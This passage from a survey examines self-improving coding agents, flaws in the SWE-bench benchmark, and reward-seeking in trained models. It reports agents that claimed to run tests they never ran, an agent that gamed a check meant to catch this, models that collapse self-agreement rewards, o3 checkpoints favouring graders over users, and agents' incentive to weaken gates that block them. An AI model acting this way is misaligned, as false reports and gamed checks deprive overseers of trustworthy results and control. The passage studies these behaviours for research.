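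After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. These tasks are real problems reported in open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to attempt a task several times and choose the best result. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. When they kept only the newest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder.

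The Polyglot result also shows how a score used for selection tends to overstate the winner's ability, since an agent that comes first among many on a short test has usually been somewhat lucky as well as good. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the system used during the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Most of the improvement was not luck, however. When a newer language model replaced the original, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although it had never seen those tasks. Evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score much less, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

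The agents also sometimes reported running tests they had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, describes an attempt to remove this fault by scoring agents on a check for it. Many of the resulting changes helped, but one agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault. Judged by score alone, it would have seemed the best solution. The researchers noticed the problem because the system records every change.

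### What SWE-bench was measuring

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

The first was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

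The second reason was that models had seen some of the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human repair, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page for its own results on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed". The group had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%.

Poor work can also pass tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed code changes that had passed the automatic tests, and would have rejected many of them.

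These faults do not cancel the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. It used the same language model at the start and the end, so memorised answers alone cannot explain its rise from 20% to 50%, though a better program may have helped the model use what it remembered. The faults matter more as scores rise, because an honest attempt at a repair cannot pass the tests for a larger share of the remaining tasks. Selection then favours agents that guess what the tests check for.

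### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to which agents should have successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is also a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After each run, they compared each agent's value on the measure used to choose parents with the best score that any of its descendants had reached.

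| System | Measure used to choose parents | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The combined score of the agent and its descendants | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none, so an agent's own score predicts its descendants' performance only weakly. The correlations in the table give more weight to agents with more test results. Without this weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.406 and 0.444 for the other two systems, while its correlation on Polyglot rises to 0.873. Each system also produced its own family tree, so the three rows describe different sets of agents.

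The new measure borrows the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade", which means an ancestor together with all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, the estimate of its promise is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \text{tests passed by } a'}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \text{tests taken by } a'}$$

Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10 and its two children pass 3 out of 10 each. Agent B passes 4 out of 10, but its children pass 6 and 8. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 12 of 30 tests, or 40%, and B's has passed 18 of 30, or 60%. A looks like the better parent by its own score, but B ranks higher by the clade measure. The success-story algorithm similarly credited a change with all the reward that later changes brought in.

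The system draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade, given the results so far, and picks the clade with the highest draw rather than the one with the highest percentage. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still gets chosen now and then. The system also separates testing from reproduction, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing and shift that effort to an older one.

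The Huxley-Gödel Machine improved an agent's score on a 60-task version of SWE-bench from 40% to 56.7% with 800 task evaluations, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computation, using 517 processor-hours against 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, after removing the tasks that the two sets share. It solved 40.1%, about the same as a leading human-designed agent with the same language model (39.6%) and more than the agent it had started from (34.8%). Its improvement therefore extended beyond the tasks used to evolve it.

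The paper also proves that perfect knowledge of a clade's future would be enough to reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that proofs use up no resources. Schmidhuber's machine has only one lifetime, and its proofs use up part of it, so the result applies better to the development of software agents than to a robot. In either case, the clade measure adds up scores on the same benchmark, so if that benchmark rewards guessing the names of functions, the measure will favor the clade whose members guess best.

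### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change the step that determined which part of their code to improve. People had designed that step for coding tasks. If the benchmark had tested poetry, an agent that wrote better poems would not necessarily have been better at editing its own code.

Hyperagents, a later system by Zhang and colleagues, makes this step editable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with Gödel Agent, an earlier system with the same freedom. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their agents had learned to improve themselves in general. They took agents that had evolved on judging papers and designing robot rewards, and gave them 50 rounds on an unfamiliar task, grading olympiad mathematics. They froze the part that makes the changes, so any gain would depend on what that part had already learned.

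| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the part that does tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the part that makes changes | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes changes. In the earlier runs, that part had given itself a permanent memory and a way to track which changes had helped, both of which are useful in almost any field. For example, it noted that one version was too harsh on papers, and later that a change about ten versions afterwards had overcorrected.

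The advantage was mainly a head start. When all agents kept improving themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues say they kept the scoring and the choice of parents out of the agents' reach for experimental stability and safety, and they leave letting agents adapt them to future work. The tasks and the language model also stayed fixed. Preliminary results suggest that agents can improve the rule for choosing parents. The evaluators evolve in the system of Iacob and colleagues, but even that system relies on a fixed set of examples, so people keep control of some final test in all these systems.

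### How much a system may change before its evidence runs out

A fixed test still becomes less informative as an agent gains more ways to pass it. Charles Wang and colleagues state this precisely for systems that learn to sort things into two classes.

They use a standard measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree $d$ that sort points on a line into positive and negative have a VC dimension of $d+1$. Polynomials of degree 1 can produce any labelling of two points but not of three, because a straight line crosses zero at most once and so cannot give the labels plus, minus, plus.

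A system that modifies itself may move from one family of models to another. What matters is everything it could reach by its own rules for accepting changes. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the union of all the families that it could reach, the theorem says that the system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K \quad \text{for some finite } K$$

With enough data, the system is guaranteed to come close to the best model in $\mathcal{G}$, whatever process produces the data. The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to $K$, so a system capped at degree 99 would need about ten times as much as one capped at degree 9. Without a cap, no finite amount of data is sure to be enough, because for any number of examples the system can reach a model that fits them perfectly and gets the next ones wrong.

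Limiting each family of rules separately is not enough, because many small, harmless changes can add up to unlimited flexibility. Suppose an agent holds one fixed rule at a time. Each family then contains a single rule and has a VC dimension of zero. But if the agent can swap its rule for any other, the union of these families contains every possible rule, and its VC dimension has no limit.

Designers can keep the guarantee by using the two conditions described earlier as gates. The capacity gate caps the flexibility of the whole family from which new models may come, and designers fix that family beforehand. The validation gate sets the improvement that a new model must show on separate data:

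$$\hat R_V(\text{new}) \le \hat R_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the error rate on the separate data, $\varepsilon_V$ is the most that rate is likely to differ from the true error rate, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Suppose $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.02, $\tau$ is 0.01 and the old model's measured error is 0.30. The new model's measured error must then be 0.25 or less. In the worst case, the old model's true error is 0.28 and the new one's is 0.27, an improvement of 0.01. $\varepsilon_V$ counts twice because both measurements may be wrong, in opposite directions.

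The system can use the same separate data for many changes if nobody adjusts the gates after seeing the results. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best model within the cap has an error of 0.10, the system can accept at most 20 changes that each reduce the error by at least 0.01.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Large neural networks often learn well even though their capacity is far too high for guarantees of this kind, so a system without a cap may do well in practice. The theorem also assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of a robot's data. The capacity of a coding agent that can write any Python program is also hard to calculate. Wang and colleagues suggest using a computable upper limit instead, but admit that finding one that remains valid when an agent changes several parts of itself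 is an open problem.

The gates need protection too, because an agent optimizing for higher utility has an incentive to weaken any gate that blocks it. Wang and colleagues accept that this leads to a regress in which each guard needs another guard, and they do not claim to have fully solved it. They prefer to require that any change to the gates preserve the cap, which makes the cap a protected standard in the sense of the protected-or-open argument.

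An agent's capacity also affects how it learns from people's corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues that an agent whose capacity far exceeds its supply of corrective examples can store each correction as an isolated exception. For example, a robot told not to vacuum at night while the baby sleeps might obey but still run the washing machine.

### Repairing some tasks and breaking others

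Coding agents usually learn from their failures, so they are likely to propose changes that fix failed tasks. These changes can also make the agents worse at tasks they used to do well. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when such a change to a harness (the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model) is worth adopting.

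Let $Z$ be the share of tasks that the agent currently fails. Let $L$ be the improvement that a change brings on those tasks, measured as a share of all tasks, and let $\delta$ be the largest average change it makes to performance on the others. Then

$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1-Z)\,\delta$$

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a rewrite fixes a quarter of them, so $L$ is 0.10. If performance on the other 60% changes by at most 0.10 on average, the loss there cannot exceed 0.06, and the rewrite gains at least 0.04 overall. If performance there can change by up to 0.20, the loss could reach 0.12, and the rewrite might do more harm than good.

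Cai and colleagues turn this into a rule that also allows for measurement error, and prove that the guaranteed gains from successive changes add up with high probability. But the rule counts any permitted change on previously successful tasks as a possible loss, so it can't approve improvements once the agent's success rate is above a certain ceiling. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the total measurement error is 0.02, the ceiling is about 93.3%, and an agent that already succeeds on 94% of tasks can't improve further under the rule. A second rule uses each candidate's measured losses on those tasks instead, and can approve improvements above the ceiling.

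Progress near the top still takes many tests under any rule. For a given failure rate, the minimum number of tests needed in the worst case doubles each time the gap to a perfect average reward halves. A benchmark score can therefore stop rising while the agents are still producing good changes, because telling those changes from bad ones would take more tests than is practical.

In one experiment, a language model produced 288 changes to a program that solves data-science problems. The original validation, which used 48 tasks for each group of candidates, approved only two changes. On later tests, between 26% and 39% of the changes met a target for improvement, depending on how the model had generated them, though these figures were very uncertain. One rejected change had an estimated improvement of 14.6 percentage points on failed tasks, but the data could guarantee only 3.8 points, and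 approval required 5. Fresh tests of that change later supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

### Models that grade themselves

Evaluation would take far fewer resources if a model could reward itself. In 2025 several research groups tried this with mathematics problems, using reward signals that require no answer key.

One such signal is a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) used this method to raise a small model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition by about 211%. Another is the model's own confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) rewarded a model for being sure of its answers, and it did about as well on mathematics benchmarks as one trained with the correct answers.

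The gains may not last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that training by majority vote at first rivalled training on correct answers, but that performance collapsed suddenly and completely after enough training. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that rewards based on a model's internal signals also improved performance early on, but that it later fell below its starting level.

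A reward can raise a model's accuracy while making some of its errors permanent. Suppose that on 70 questions out of 100 the model's most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30 its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one only 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. If the reward teaches it always to give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. The model has become more consistent without learning any new mathematics, and it now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time.

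From there, the reward can't raise the model's accuracy any further, and the model has a much easier way to agree with itself. If it answers "7" to every question, all its answers match and it earns the maximum reward, while its accuracy falls almost to zero. This is another form of the prediction-seeking agent's delusion box. Majority voting works while agreement among the model's answers is evidence that they are correct, but training on agreement gradually makes it useless as evidence.

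### Do systems selected by a score come to aim at it?

A system can score well without caring about its score, just as an animal can leave many offspring while wanting only food. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't need agents that want a high score for its own sake. The program instructs each agent to improve its results and uses an archive to select among agents. Because the language model stays fixed, selection changes only the agents' code and instructions.

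Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it could produce a motive that nobody wrote down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) looked for such a motive in OpenAI's o3. They took versions of the model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader favoured one kind of behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what they had been taught the grader favoured.

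This is better evidence than a high score, because a reward-seeking model and a helpful one would both score well wherever graders and users agree. It does not establish the model's ultimate goal, since pleasing the grader could be a derived goal. The model also had no safety training, so it is hard to say how strong the tendency would be in a released model.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. It predicts that training on a wider variety of tasks, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across all of them. If a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1% of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be rewarded in all 100.

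Doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, and variety would favour it too wherever graders reward it. Seeking reward leads to different behaviour only when graders make mistakes, as the faulty SWE-bench tests do. Better tests would reduce the advantage of seeking reward, but designers would have to find the faulty tests before the model learned to exploit them.

### Many measures in place of one number

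Agents may exploit the weaknesses of any single score, so designers could use many. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (August 2026), Goertzel proposed an "evaluation ecology" for systems that help build their successors. It records a profile of each system that includes breadth, learning, transfer between fields, calibration (how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy), cost and how easily people can govern it.

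Groups of AI agents would add one mechanism at a time, such as a new method of reasoning, and test each new version against the previous one under the same conditions. They would then promote, set aside or reject the mechanism. The tests would take place in ten environments, including a maze, a simulated science laboratory and a collection of software projects.

Much of the proposal concerns testing the tests. Goertzel would give each one to deliberately bad agents to make sure they score badly. One such agent might repair a program's visible faults while breaking something the tests don't cover. Designers would keep some tasks secret until they had frozen the candidate's code. They could also replace part of an agent with a perfect version to see what a test measures. For example, if an agent that keeps getting lost in the maze succeeds when it has a perfect map, it was failing because of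 its map rather than its planning.

These precautions address several of the faults in SWE-bench, and ten environments would be harder for an agent to exploit than one. But somebody still has to decide what to do when the measures disagree, which Goertzel expects to happen often. For example, a mechanism for careful deliberation would help the system with hard problems but slow it down on easy ones.

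Suppose a change raises a system's reasoning score from 60 to 70 and lowers its memory score from 50 to 45. The average rises from 55 to 57.5, but the lowest score falls by 5. A designer who looks only at the average will accept the change. Goertzel says the weakest abilities should count at least as much as the average, and by that standard the loss of 5 outweighs the gain of 2.5. He does not say how much more they might count, or how to weigh ability against cost or ease of governance.

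Designers could avoid weighting the measures by accepting only changes that improve some and worsen none. This rule would reject the deliberation mechanism because it slightly reduces speed, and with more measures, the rule would block useful changes over small losses more often. Goertzel would instead add controls to limit the loss and have people intervene when a measure misses something morally or socially important. Those people would supply part of the fitness function each time they overruled the measures.
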